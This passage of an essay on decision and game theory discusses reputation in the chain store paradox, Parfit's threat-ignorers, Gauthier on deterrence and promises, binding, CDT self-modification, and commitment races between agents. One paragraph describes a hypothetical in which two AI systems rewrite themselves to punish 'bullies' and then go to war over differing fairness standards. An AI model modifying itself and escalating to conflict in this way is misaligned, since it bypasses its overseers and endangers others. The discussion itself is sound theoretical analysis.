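We can work out the required doubt backwards from the last town. The competitor there stays out if the chance of a price war is at least 1/2. An ordinary chain won't fight in that town, so the competitor stays out only if it believes the chain is a rock with a probability of at least 1/2. One town earlier, a probability of 1/4 is enough. An ordinary chain would fight there just often enough that a price war raises this probability from 1/4 to 1/2, which makes the total chance of a price war 1/2. The required probability halves again with each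 earlier town. It is 1/64 with six towns left, which is still above 1%, and 1/128 with seven left, which is below 1%.

The first 14 competitors therefore stay out, and the 15th enters. From then on the chain sometimes fights and sometimes gives way. An ordinary chain expects to earn 14 × 5 + 6 × 2 = 82, more than twice what it earned when everyone was certain it was rational. It also meets the rock standard, because if it had fought in every town, the competitors would have treated it exactly as they would have treated the rock, and it wouldn't have earned more. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the chain is a rock would keep out the first of the 20 competitors.

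The competitors' doubt has to be about whether the chain is a rock by nature. Suppose instead that the chain has a small chance of being able to commit itself, chooses whether to do so, and knows that competitors sometimes misread its choice. If they are confident about what the chain would choose, they will treat any contrary sign as an error. The chain then gains nothing by committing itself, and the paradox returns.

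### Patient players and short-lived opponents

*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) generalized this result to games without a last round. One lasting player faces a new opponent each round, and the two move simultaneously. Each opponent plays only once and has seen all the earlier moves. The opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the lasting player is a rock fixed on the action it would most like to commit to. If the lasting player is patient enough, it earns at least almost as much in every Nash equilibrium as it would have earned by committing to that action.

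The reason is that opponents can be surprised only so many times. This is easiest to see in a chain store game with no last town, even though its players move in turn. A competitor enters only if it thinks the chance of a price war is at most one half. If the chain fights anyway, the probability competitors assign to its being a rock at least doubles. Starting from 1%, six price wars raise that probability to at least 64%, so no competitor enters after that.

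At worst, the chain gets nothing from the first six towns and 5 from each town after that. If it values each town 1% less than the one before, this is worth an average of 4.71 per town. At 10% less, the average is 2.66, still more than the 2 it would get by sharing the market. In the ten-dollar game, where refusing the rock is more tempting, a player with a 1% chance of being a $9 rock may face 39 refusals before everyone gives in, so it needs much more patience.

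A good reputation doesn't always help, even for a patient player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent that plays only once will defect against both a "cooperate" rock and a "defect" rock, so the best commitment is "defect", which gives a payoff of 1. A reputation for playing tit-for-tat doesn't help either, because each opponent is gone before the player can retaliate.

When the players move in turn, Fudenberg and Levine have to modify the theorem because the opponents may never see how the player would have acted. Competitors that stay out don't find out whether the chain would have fought, but this doesn't hurt the chain, which wanted them to stay out. It does hurt a garage that wants a reputation for honest repairs. If drivers stay away because they expect the garage to cheat them, it has no cars to repair and can't show them that it is honest.

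The result is also much weaker against an opponent that stays in the game and is patient too. Suppose one competitor faces the chain in all 20 towns. It earns 20 by staying out everywhere, but if it enters every town and the chain gives way after nine price wars, it earns 22 from the other 11. It may therefore keep entering even when it is nearly sure that the chain will fight in the next town, which a competitor with only one town would never do. The chain can still afford to fight up to 11 times, so each side has a reason to try to outlast the other, as with the stubborn bargainers who both imitate rocks.

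A patient opponent may even refuse to yield when it is almost certain that the player is a rock. It fears that an ordinary player might respond to yielding by making worse demands later, and if it always refuses, it never finds out whether this is true. One remedy is for the player to see the opponent's moves imperfectly. The player then sometimes rewards or punishes the opponent by mistake, so the opponent learns how the player reacts to every kind of behaviour. The player can again secure nearly the value of its best commitment, but only if it is far more patient than its opponent.

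## Parfit's island: making oneself ignore threats

The chain store in Selten's paradox can't profit from copying an "always fight" rock, because its competitors know that it isn't one. It would have to become the rock, and its competitors would have to see that it had. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined people who can change themselves in this way and show others that they have. They are transparent, meaning they can't lie convincingly, perhaps because lie detectors have become cheap and accurate. They are also "never self-denying", meaning they never do what they believe will be worse for themselves.

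Suppose one of them turns himself into a *threat-fulfiller*, who always carries out his threats, even at a loss to himself. He is otherwise as selfish as before, so he makes a threat only if he expects to gain by it. The others can see that he means it, and giving in is better for them than having the threat carried out. He can therefore demand the largest share of any joint venture, or enslave the others by threatening to destroy everyone, himself included.

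Their defence is to become *threat-ignorers*, who ignore threats even when they know this will be worse for them. A threat-fulfiller won't threaten a transparent threat-ignorer, because he would have to carry out the threat and suffer for it. Parfit thought it would probably be best for each person to become trustworthy as well, so that others would make agreements with them. A trustworthy threat-ignorer is very close to the agent Yudkowsky recommended forty years later, which accepts good offers and doesn't respond to threats. But Parfit denied that ignoring a threat is always rational.

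### The captive and the coconut

Parfit imagines two people on a desert island. The captor is a threat-fulfiller with a bomb that could blow up the island, and he forces the captive to work by threatening to set it off. Killing him wouldn't help, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. The captive then manages to become a threat-ignorer, and the captor can see this. The captor hadn't threatened to punish such a change, so the slavery ends.

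Later, the captor forgets for a moment that the captive has changed. He threatens to blow them both up unless the captive gives him a coconut. The captive refuses, and both die.

Parfit gives no numbers, so suppose that death is worth 0 to the captive, a life of slavery 1 and a life of freedom 100, and that there is a 1% chance the captor will lapse in this way.

| Captive's policy | On average, before changing | After the threat | After the threat, if rescuers have landed |
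|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore threats | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Yield to threats | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Parfit added the rescuers in a later paper, *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), because a captive might not mind dying if the alternative was more slavery.

Yudkowsky's exception doesn't cover this captor, who has only forgotten whom he is dealing with and isn't accepting a loss to punish a way of deciding. As in Bomb, the same-seat comparison depends on when the rock takes the agent's place. A "yield" rock does 98 points worse than the captive if both start before the change, but up to 100 points better if it takes over after the threat.

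Parfit judges the two decisions separately. Becoming a threat-ignorer was rational, because it brought a great and nearly certain benefit. If the captive could do this only by coming to believe that ignoring threats is rational, then acquiring that belief was rational too. But refusing the coconut is irrational, because it is disastrous for the captive and helps nobody, so in Parfit's view the captive is at most "rationally irrational".

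Parfit rejects the principle, which he calls G2, that if it is rational for someone to make himself believe that an act is rational, then the act *is* rational. The captive's death is his counterexample. He also has a logical objection to using G2 to defend ignoring threats. The captive acquired the new belief because doing so was rational according to the theory of self-interest, but the belief contradicts that theory. If the theory is true, the belief is false, and if the theory is false, it provides no evidence for the belief. Parfit later imagined a demon who rewards people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless they are called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie. People would benefit from believing this, but it would still be false.

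In another of Parfit's cases, based on an idea of Schelling's, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, and shouts, "I love my children. So please kill them." He is now like a rock in that no threat can make him open the safe, so the robber's best choice is to leave. It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though he acts irrationally under its influence.

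In an appendix, Parfit considers what happens as more people change their dispositions. At best, becoming a threat-ignorer keeps people as well off as they were before there were threats. The big gains go to the first threat-fulfillers, at other people's expense. Whatever the others do, each person probably gains by becoming both a threat-fulfiller and a threat-ignorer. But if everyone does this, the threats stop working and the risk of a fatal mistake remains, so they may all be worse off than if nobody had changed. Unlike these dispositions, trustworthiness can benefit everyone at once.

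### Gauthier and the failure of deterrence

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that an act could be rational because the plan or disposition behind it was rational. In a 1984 article on nuclear deterrence, he considered a state that prevents attacks by intending to retaliate, although retaliating after an attack would only make things worse. He argued that if it is rational to form this intention, it is also rational to carry it out when deterrence fails.

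David Lewis replied in *Devil's Bargains* that he disagreed with only one small part of the article, but the vital one. He insisted on judging the intention and the act separately. He also thought no paradox arises if retaliating would serve some real purpose at the time, for example because the state has staked its reputation on doing so.

Gregory Kavka had described a moral version of the problem in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*. It may be right to intend to retaliate, because the intention prevents a war, even though retaliating would be wrong. Someone too decent to form the intention might then have a moral reason to corrupt themselves. Dworkin (1985) cites Kavka's paper, along with Gauthier's article, in *Nuclear Intentions*.

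Gauthier replied to Lewis that one can't accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit thinks this reply confuses what a policy needs with what it causes. Deterrence needs only the intention to retaliate, and if it works, nobody retaliates. Similarly, the captive needed a disposition to refuse, but the refusal that kills him is an unwelcome side effect of that disposition.

Gauthier at first accepted that the captive should refuse the coconut. According to Parfit, he later required that the disposition must actually have made the captive's life better, not just have seemed likely to. Parfit then changed the story so that the disposition had once saved the captive's life. On Gauthier's revised view, the captive should again refuse and die, even with the rescuers on the beach. Parfit saw no reason to keep acting on a disposition just because it had been useful in the past.

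Parfit made a similar objection using the example of the drugged man, who burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. If the robber saw him take the drug and already knows its effect, burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. But being insane is still useful to the man at that moment, so Gauthier's view seems to imply that burning them is rational.

### Promises and threats in 1994

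In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) gives up his earlier defence of deterrence. He begins with two farmers who would both gain by harvesting together. The first farmer is about to retire to Florida, and his crops are ready a week before the second's. Once the second farmer has helped him, he has nothing to gain by helping in return. If he knows that he will therefore refuse, he can't sincerely promise to return the help, and if he can't lie convincingly either, both farmers harvest alone.

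Gauthier therefore judges a way of deliberating by its whole effect on the agent's life, including the agreements it makes possible. His rule is that one should keep a commitment if one expects keeping it to be better than having made no commitment. Otherwise, one should do whatever is now best. The farmer should return the help, because helping and being helped is better than harvesting alone. Someone who has offered $100 for a thing that is worth $100 to them should also pay, even though the owner would have sold it for $50, because the deal is no worse than no deal.

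Threats that fail don't pass this test. Suppose two neighbours maintain a lane together, and one threatens to let it decay if the other stops helping. The other stops anyway. If the first neighbour carries out the threat, he loses a lane that he would rather have maintained alone. He would have been better off never making the threat, so he shouldn't carry it out. If he knows this beforehand, he can't sincerely make the threat.

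However, the rule also prevents some useful promises. Gauthier describes a farmer who gets 5 by harvesting alone. If he accepts help and returns it, he has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0, for an average of

$$0.8(8) + 0.2(0) = 6.4.$$

If he is unlucky, keeping his promise leaves him with less than the 5 he would have had without it, so by Gauthier's rule he should break it. His neighbour gets 9 by working alone and 10 if the farmer returns the help, but only

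$$0.8(10) + 0.2(0) = 8$$

if the farmer returns it only when he is lucky. The neighbour therefore doesn't help, and the farmer gets 5. An "always return help" rock in his place would have averaged 6.4. The neighbour isn't punishing anyone here, and just doesn't want to help for nothing.

Gauthier solves this by letting agents adopt policies that cover many promises or threats. A firm may retaliate at a loss against a competitor who cuts prices if its policy of retaliating still leaves it better off than having no such policy. We can apply this to the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, where a successful threat earns the threatener 4 points more than mutual defection and pressing Nuke loses them 101. Someone who makes only one threat therefore shouldn't carry it out if it fails. But someone who expects at least 26 successes for each failure can rationally press Nuke, because 26 successes gain 104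 points.

However, a rational agent can't sincerely make a threat if carrying it out would lose the agent more than a policy of making threats could ever gain, no matter how unlikely the threat is to fail. Gauthier calls such threats *apocalyptic*. If Nuke is infinitely bad, as in the 2010 version of the game, every threat to use it is apocalyptic. Gauthier also suspects that a policy of making threats might be rational only towards people who are less than fully rational, because fully rational people may respond with a policy of resisting threats.

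The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh describes Gauthier's 1984 theory as making both promises and threats rational, and Gauthier's 1994 theory as making only promises rational. His description of the 1994 theory fits its rule for single threats, but not what Gauthier says about policies. MacIntosh argues that both theories actually approve the same acts as the standard view, on which neither promises nor threats are rational, and that a correct theory would approve both promises and threats.

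Applying Gauthier's test to policies also brings back Parfit's problem. Suppose the captive had forty years left to live and was free for one of them before the fatal threat. That year was worth 2.5, more than the 1 he would have got from a lifetime of slavery, so he is still better off than if he had never adopted the policy of ignoring threats. The test therefore seems to require him to refuse the coconut and die, even though handing it over would give him 39 more years of freedom.

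### A million dollars for an intention

Kavka's toxin puzzle, as Gauthier retells it, is about a promise to oneself. A rich scholar will put a million dollars in your bank account at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at judging intentions, but he doesn't care whether you drink it.

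By eight o'clock, the money is either in your account or it isn't, and drinking the toxin only makes you ill. If you know this will stop you from drinking it, you can't sincerely intend to drink it, so you don't get the money. A rock that always drinks the toxin would get the million if the scholar could read it as easily as he reads you.

Kavka thought it couldn't be rational to drink the toxin. Gauthier disagrees, and points out that most people would accept a million dollars to be tied to a couch overnight with a tube in their mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin at eight. Simply deciding to drink the toxin is a less unpleasant way to earn the same money.

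An objector can agree that it would be best to decide to drink the toxin, if one could, and still say that drinking it is pointless when the time comes. Gauthier replies that it is mad "not to be the sort of person who would drink". But Parfit could say this too, because it is a claim about what sort of person to be, which he judges separately from the act.

Someone who drinks the toxin ends the day rich and ill, and doesn't regret the bargain. This makes the toxin puzzle a much easier case for Gauthier than the island, where acting on the intention does the captive more harm than any good that could still come of it.

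### Agents who can't bind themselves

The couch works because you no longer make the later decision. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that some rational agents do badly only because they can't bind themselves like this, and that we shouldn't blame their decision theory. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) calls this claim the Binding Principle and argues against it.

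In Satan's Apple, one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster so that he finishes in two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, a loss of 10 for her.

Accepting or refusing a single piece can't change whether Eve takes infinitely many, so whatever she does about the others, she is better off accepting the piece in front of her. By this reasoning she accepts them all and ends with 1 - 10 = -9. A rock that took no pieces would get 0, and one that took only the first ten would get 0.999. Eve does worse than both, even though nobody predicts her choices or punishes her for how she makes them.

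If Eve could bind herself at the start, she would commit to taking some large but finite number of pieces. The Binding Principle therefore excuses her decision theory. But the principle doesn't always excuse CDT. Meacham describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. A CDT agent that can bind itself still can't affect the prediction, so it takes both boxes and almost certainly gets only $1,000.

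EDT agents can also need to bind themselves. In a case that Meacham takes from Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. Whether the prediction is a win or a loss, an EDT agent expects to be $1 better off betting on the Red Sox. It bets on them every time and on average loses $7, while a rock that always bets on the Yankees gains $7. Before the first prediction, the EDT agent would want to bind itself to betting like the rock.

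### A CDT agent that rewrites itself

If an agent can change its own decision rule, CDT recommends that it become a one-boxer before a predictor examines it, for the same reason that CDT recommends accepting a binding commitment to take one box.

But CDT doesn't recommend becoming an agent that one-boxes in every case. Suppose the agent will face ten Newcomb problems, each with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Six of the predictors will examine the agent after it has rewritten itself. The other four have already examined it and filled their boxes. The expected payoffs in dollars are as follows.

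| Rule the agent ends up with | Six later examinations | Four earlier examinations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, unchanged | 66,000 | 44,000 | 110,000 |
| The rule CDT chooses to install | 5,940,000 | 44,000 | 5,984,000 |
| Always take one box | 5,940,000 | 3,960,000 | 9,900,000 |

The CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can change what is in the four boxes already filled. Taking one box in those problems would cost it $1,000 each time, so it installs a rule that takes one box only if the predictor examined it after the change. LessWrong writers call the resulting agent "Son-of-CDT". The change can affect only predictions based on information the predictor gets afterwards, whenever she fills the boxes. If she fills them in ten years using a brain scan from yesterday, rewriting the rule today is too late.

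However, the four earlier predictors could have foreseen the rewriting, so they would probably have left the million if the agent were going to install "always take one box". The agent ignores this for the same reason it would take both boxes in an ordinary Newcomb problem. Self-modification therefore moves the dispute between CDT and LDT to an earlier decision without settling it.

Defenders of LDT say that a good decision rule wouldn't need rewriting. An LDT agent takes one box in all ten problems, no matter when the predictors examined it. This is why Yudkowsky objects to describing LDT as a set of commitments. Gauthier similarly complained that the standard view left the rational agent with "the task of outwitting her own rationality".

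Parfit replies that a theory does not fail just because it is *self-effacing*, meaning that it recommends that people stop believing it. If people follow its advice and do better as a result, the theory has achieved its aim. He sees no reason to assume that the best theory of rationality must recommend believing it, though it would be nice if it did.

LDT can be self-effacing too. If someone offered $100 to every agent that had stopped using LDT by noon, an LDT agent would have a reason to rewrite itself. LDT's defenders would call this problem unfair, so they can claim only that an LDT agent should expect to keep using LDT when the problems it faces are fair.

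### LDT as a theory of commitment

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, a LessWrong post from 2023 or later, suggests avoiding the argument over rationality. It asks readers to make a "great commitment" to always do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Anyone who does so will act much like a follower of functional decision theory, without having to claim that a choice can affect the past or that burning to death in Bomb is rational.

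The post illustrates this with Parfit's Hitchhiker. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who is nearly perfect at predicting people will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him $1,000 on arrival. He has no way to make you pay. A CDT agent would keep the money once it was safe, so the driver leaves it to die. A "pay" rock loses $1,000 and lives. Someone who made the great commitment before going into the desert also pays, but still feels that it is a waste of money.

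This position is closer to Parfit's than to Yudkowsky's. The post describes commitment theory as the study of how we should "force our future selves to be irrational", which is what the captive did. But its author prefers the usual account of LDT and thinks the new framing fails, because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions. One also still needs a theory of what would have happened otherwise to work out which commitments would have been good, especially when the other agent is similar but not identical to oneself.

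The post calls the great commitment "tautologically" good, but a CDT agent facing the ten Newcomb problems would disagree, because it would expect the commitment to cost it $4,000 on the boxes that are already filled. The author answers that this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been predicting them accurately enough to tell whether they would make the commitment or adopt functional decision theory. That seems right for people, but it doesn't help Meacham's agent, whose predictor made its prediction before the agent was born.

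### What to be, what to build and what to do

There is little disagreement about what sort of agent the captive should be. CDT, LDT, Parfit and Gauthier can all recommend becoming a threat-ignorer, as long as the captor will notice the change and is unlikely to forget it. They may recommend something else if the captive is hard to read or the captor has already committed himself to punishing the change.

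Someone *building* an agent can choose its dispositions before any predictor has examined it. A CDT designer would therefore build one that takes one box in all ten Newcomb problems, if the predictors haven't yet learned anything about the design. The designer may also accept losses that the agent wouldn't. If the designer builds a hundred captives to ignore threats, on average 99 go free and one dies, for a total of 9,900. If the designer builds them to yield, the total is 100. But the captive about to die gains nothing from the freedom of the other 99.

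Parfit's argument therefore supports Yudkowsky's conclusion about how to build an agent, at least among transparent agents who rarely make mistakes, but not the further claim that a *rational* agent would refuse the coconut. That claim also requires something like G2, or an independent reason for judging acts by the policies they belong to.

Parfit advises a captive who has already heard the threat to hand over the coconut. Under Gauthier's test, it seems he should refuse as long as the policy of ignoring threats has left him better off than he would have been without it. An LDT agent would ask whether it should have allowed for an exception in advance. "Ignore threats unless ignoring them would be disastrous" is useless as a policy, because ignoring the captor's threats is always disastrous if he carries them out. "Ignore threats until rescuers arrive" would save the captive from dying over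 a coconut on the last day. But a captor who knew about this exception would wait for the boat, and then he could demand much more than a coconut.

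## Commitment races: both sides try to become the rock

Parfit's captive goes free because he changes himself before the captor thinks of threatening to punish the change. If the captor had thought of that threat first, the captive would have stayed a slave. Thomas Schelling argued more generally in his 1956 essay on bargaining that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. This gives both sides a reason to bind themselves first.

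Game theorists study the problem with the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight on ("dare"). The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Swerve | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Dare | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If a driver throws her steering wheel out of the window while the other driver watches, she turns herself into a "dare" rock. The other driver can now get 1 by swerving or 0 by crashing, so he swerves and she gets 5.

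### Two drivers who both reason as first movers

Even a driver who still has her steering wheel may be tempted to reason as if she moved first. She thinks the other driver is clever enough to foresee her choice and respond to it. If she dares, he will swerve and she will get 5. If she swerves, he will dare and she will get 1. So she dares, and if he reasons the same way, he dares too and they crash.

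The philosopher Edward McClennen thought this absurd result discredited the standard game-theory assumption that rational players foresee each other's choices. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, agreed that the reasoning is absurd but denied that it follows from the assumption. The driver can reasonably believe that if she *is going to* dare, the other driver expects it, because she thinks they will both work out what is rational. It doesn't follow that if she *were to* dare, he would have expected it.

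Gibbard compares her to someone good at arithmetic who has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by ticking the right total on a list. This person can trust that if they are going to tick $130, the total is $130. But ticking $130 because it is more than $125 would be wishful thinking.

According to Gibbard, the correct test is whether a choice does at least as well against the best reply to it as any alternative would do against *that same reply*. Daring passes because the best reply is to swerve, and against a swerver, daring earns 5 and swerving earns 3. Swerving also passes because the best reply is to dare, and against a darer, swerving earns 1 and daring earns 0. The test doesn't settle which driver should swerve, and if each driver chooses the solution they prefer, both dare and crash.

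An LDT agent would say that "if I were to dare, he would have expected it" is sometimes true, for example when the other driver predicts the agent and responds, as the matcher did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But it can't be a good reason for both drivers to dare, because each would be counting on the other to respond and neither would be responding.

Without a reliable prediction, a driver has to go by probabilities. If the other driver swerves with probability $q$, daring is better when

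$$5q > 3q + 1(1-q), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Two drivers who each put this probability at one half expect 2.5 from daring and 2 from swerving, so both dare and get 0. A "swerve" rock in place of either driver would have got 1. Each driver met the averaged version of the rock standard by their own estimates, but those estimates were wrong.

Suppose instead that the drivers belong to a large population and know how many of the others dare. Daring then spreads only until drivers who dare do no better than those who swerve. How far it spreads depends on how bad a crash is.

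| Payoff from a crash | Share of drivers who dare | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 1.67 |
| -9 | 17% | 2.67 |
| -100 | 2% | 2.96 |

Everyone would get 3 if nobody dared, so making crashes worse leaves these drivers better off. This is some reason to expect sensible agents to rarely fight when fighting would be catastrophic. But drivers who don't know the true share of drivers who dare can still go wrong. Even if a crash means losing 100, two drivers who are each 99% sure the other will swerve will both dare.

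### Why it can pay to stop thinking

Daniel Kokotajlo described the *commitment races problem* on LessWrong in 2019. It arises for agents he calls consequentialists, a word he uses narrowly for agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their options and don't care how those options came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who will give in, and they yield to anyone whose threat is credible.

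In Chicken, such an agent behaves as a *follower*, finding out what the other driver will do and then making the best response.

| In the seat | Against a "dare" rock | Against a "swerve" rock | Against a follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dare" rock | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| "Swerve" rock | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Follower | 1 | 5 | 5 or 1 |

Against either rock, the follower does as well as the better of the two rocks would. When two followers meet, the one that fixes its move second gets 1, although a "dare" rock in its place would have got 5.

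Being "first" here depends on how much each side knew about the other when it committed, not on the date. A driver who throws out her steering wheel on Monday gains nothing if the other driver throws his out on Tuesday without having heard about it.

An agent can also gain this knowledge by thinking. Suppose a follower works out, from what it knows about its opponent's character, that the opponent will dare whatever happens. The follower's best response is then to swerve. If it had committed to daring before working this out, the opponent might have worked out that it had and swerved instead. So each agent has a reason to commit before it has thought much about the other. Both would gain if they could agree to think for longer, but each gains individually by stopping sooner, even though this makes a foolish commitment more likely.

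In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about such races and then modify themselves to resist and severely punish bullies. But they define bullying slightly differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. When they meet years later, they go to war because of this difference.

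Suppose A and B are dividing ten tonnes of fuel. A gains 1 point per tonne. B gains 2 points per tonne but can't use more than five, so each can gain at most 10 points.

| | Fuel for A | Fuel for B | A gains | B gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 5 tonnes | 5 tonnes | 5 | 10 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 6.67 tonnes | 3.33 tonnes | 6.67 | 6.67 |

If B insists on the first division and A on the second, they claim 11.67 tonnes between them. Both have followed the advice to accept fair offers and resist unfair demands, and neither is trying to exploit the other.

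### Does a sound agent have a reason to race?

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to someone who seems committed. His acceptance rule for low offers gives nobody a reason to commit early. In Chicken, an agent that considers 3 points each fair would swerve for a committed darer slightly less than 60% of the time. The darer then averages just under 3 points, no matter how early it committed. In the fuel example, B would let A take 6.67 tonnes slightly less than 75% of the time.

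A driver who uses the rule gets 0.6 against a "dare" rock, less than the 1 that a "swerve" rock would get. But two drivers who both use the rule swerve and get 3 each.

Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists, even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, and said that he and others had got stuck at roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn this into a general decision theory, even an informal one. Dai also thought smart agents might simply try to win the races by being as clever as they could. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know how to resolve the basic problem either, and had only been describing properties he thought a solution must have.

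The disagreement is partly about whether anything distinguishes the side that resists a demand from the side that makes it. An early LessWrong commenter illustrated this with a bar of chocolate. If a thief eats it, the owner has no reason to tweak her nose, which would leave him worse off. If he commits to doing so anyway, the thief leaves the chocolate alone. But if she has already committed to eating it whatever he does, his commitment achieves nothing. A decision theory that requires agents to act as if they had made every useful commitment applies to the thief as well as to the owner.

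DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* uses the same symmetry to object to Yudkowsky's rule, which it calls the Fair Policy. A darer may refuse to adapt to the rule for the same reason that the rule's user refuses to adapt to darers. DiGiovanni claims only that one shouldn't be very confident that opponents will adapt, not that they will always refuse.

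Drivers who always swerve weaken the rule, as the doves did in the ultimatum game. If they make up more than 60% of drivers and darers can't tell them from the rest, darers gain on average even if the others never swerve for them.

The Fair Policy would work if nearly every capable agent adopted it, but DiGiovanni doubts they will. Agents may have to bargain long before they are as capable as they could be, and two agents with the same decision theory may still have different beliefs about whom they will meet. There may also be no single best way to bargain, because the best method depends on the other agents. He accepts, however, that fair demands have an advantage, since they are compatible with more of the demands others might make.

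Martín Soto, another critic, argued that an opponent could use Yudkowsky's rule against you by checking which division you consider fair and punishing you in proportion to how far it is from theirs. Your best response would then be to adopt their idea of fairness. Yudkowsky denied that smart agents would compete to be one level more sophisticated than each other, and said that if he met an opponent that did, he would refuse anything under $9 of the $10. Soto pointed out that Yudkowsky would then lose the remaining dollar.

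Kokotajlo offered another defense of never yielding. He said nobody can exploit a rock, although they can harm it, because exploitation means that the exploiter benefits. DiGiovanni replied that this is true but trivial. Someone who harms a rock at a loss to themselves, like the threatener who nukes rocks, may be carrying out a commitment that was a good bet when they made it.

Avoiding exploitation is also a different aim from the one in Yudkowsky's claim about rocks. A "dare" rock that meets another "dare" rock gets 0 without being exploited. A "swerve" rock in its place would get 1, though it would let the other driver take 5.

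Despite his worries, Kokotajlo expects advanced agents to handle these problems better than humans, who mostly manage. He argues that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem because governments suppress it. Dai thinks humans are bad at resisting threats and fears that AI systems could learn this from them. The kidnapping example doesn't settle whether individuals can deter threats by refusing to yield, since most of the deterrence comes from the police.

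### What updatelessness leaves open

Some people expect sophisticated agents to avoid commitment races by being *updateless*. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned the facts of its situation, so it doesn't need to bind itself in advance. Soto's 2024 post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues against this expectation.

He introduces the idea with a case called counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth

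$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1{,}000) - \tfrac{1}{2}(100) = 450$$

dollars on average. An updateless agent therefore pays even after it has seen heads. A CDT agent that hasn't bound itself doesn't.

In Chicken, the other driver's move is like the coin. An agent that lets its move depend on what it learns about the other driver never gets less than 1, but if the other driver knows this, they will dare and get 5. An agent that ignores the information and dares gets either 5 or 0. Soto thinks any rule for choosing between these policies depends on the agent's initial beliefs. If two updateless agents both start confident that the other will swerve, both dare. DiGiovanni similarly says that two updateless agents who ignore each other's demands are basically back in simultaneous Chicken.

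Updatelessness can still prevent some mistakes. If A demands 6.67 tonnes of fuel only because it hasn't thought of the Nash solution, it can later do what it would have chosen had it known about that solution. But this doesn't help if A knows both solutions and expects to get away with the one that gives it more.

Yudkowsky objected to Soto's description of updateless agents as afraid of information. He said an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes because it reacts to the news as its earlier self would have wanted. Knowing a fact could harm the agent only if a perverse opponent were willing to lose something to punish it for knowing, which is the same punishment exception applied to learning.

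Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn freely. He thought the hard question is which facts it should let influence its actions, which it has to decide before it knows them. It can't learn everything first and then choose what to ignore, because that choice would depend on what it had learned. The darer in Chicken gains 5 points from a follower that finds out what she is going to do and reacts to it, so she isn't perverse in Yudkowsky's sense and the exception doesn't cover her.

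One reader suggested that agents should ignore some of what they observe but always use what they work out by thinking. No agent would then have a reason to stop thinking early. Soto replied that this works only if other agents also give up exploiting those that think things through. He thinks greater intelligence may not help much, because the opponents become more intelligent too. An agent that improves at Go will beat a human more easily, but it will find a copy of itself just as hard to beat as before.

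### Agreed procedures and blindfolds

If every agent had the same standard of fairness, A and B would divide the fuel without trouble. An agent could also commit to a procedure for reaching agreement instead of to a demand. One of Kokotajlo's readers proposed that two agents who meet should first agree on a picture of the world and then apply an accepted bargaining solution to it. Kokotajlo thought this sounded reasonable, but the agents would still need to have accepted the same solutions.

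Another reader suggested making commitments with exceptions, such as "unless I meet an agent that has committed itself to X". Kokotajlo answered that it may take a long time to think of all the right exceptions. While thinking, an agent might realise that certain opponents will threaten it whatever it does, and add an exception that lets it yield to them, which would make it a follower again.

A driver can also refuse to find out what the other has done by wearing a blindfold. If the other driver knows he is wearing it, she gains nothing by throwing away her steering wheel, because he can't see her do it. But she still has a reason to *dare*. If both drivers are blindfolded and each thinks the other has an even chance of swerving, they both *dare* and crash. Kokotajlo pointed out that putting on a blindfold is a kind of commitment, since it forces the driver to act on his initial guess.

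He also suggests a milder version, in which an agent keeps studying cooperation in general but puts off thinking in detail about what hostile agents are likely to do until it has adopted a good way of bargaining. This protects it from becoming a follower too soon, but it still has to find a good way of bargaining.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach lets both sides keep their incompatible demands but makes the resulting conflict less destructive. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider people who send representatives to play a game for them. Before the game, the people can agree to change their representatives' instructions, for example by telling them to ignore some moves. The agreement is a *safe Pareto improvement* if it leaves nobody worse off than they would have been without it, however the representatives would have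 played.

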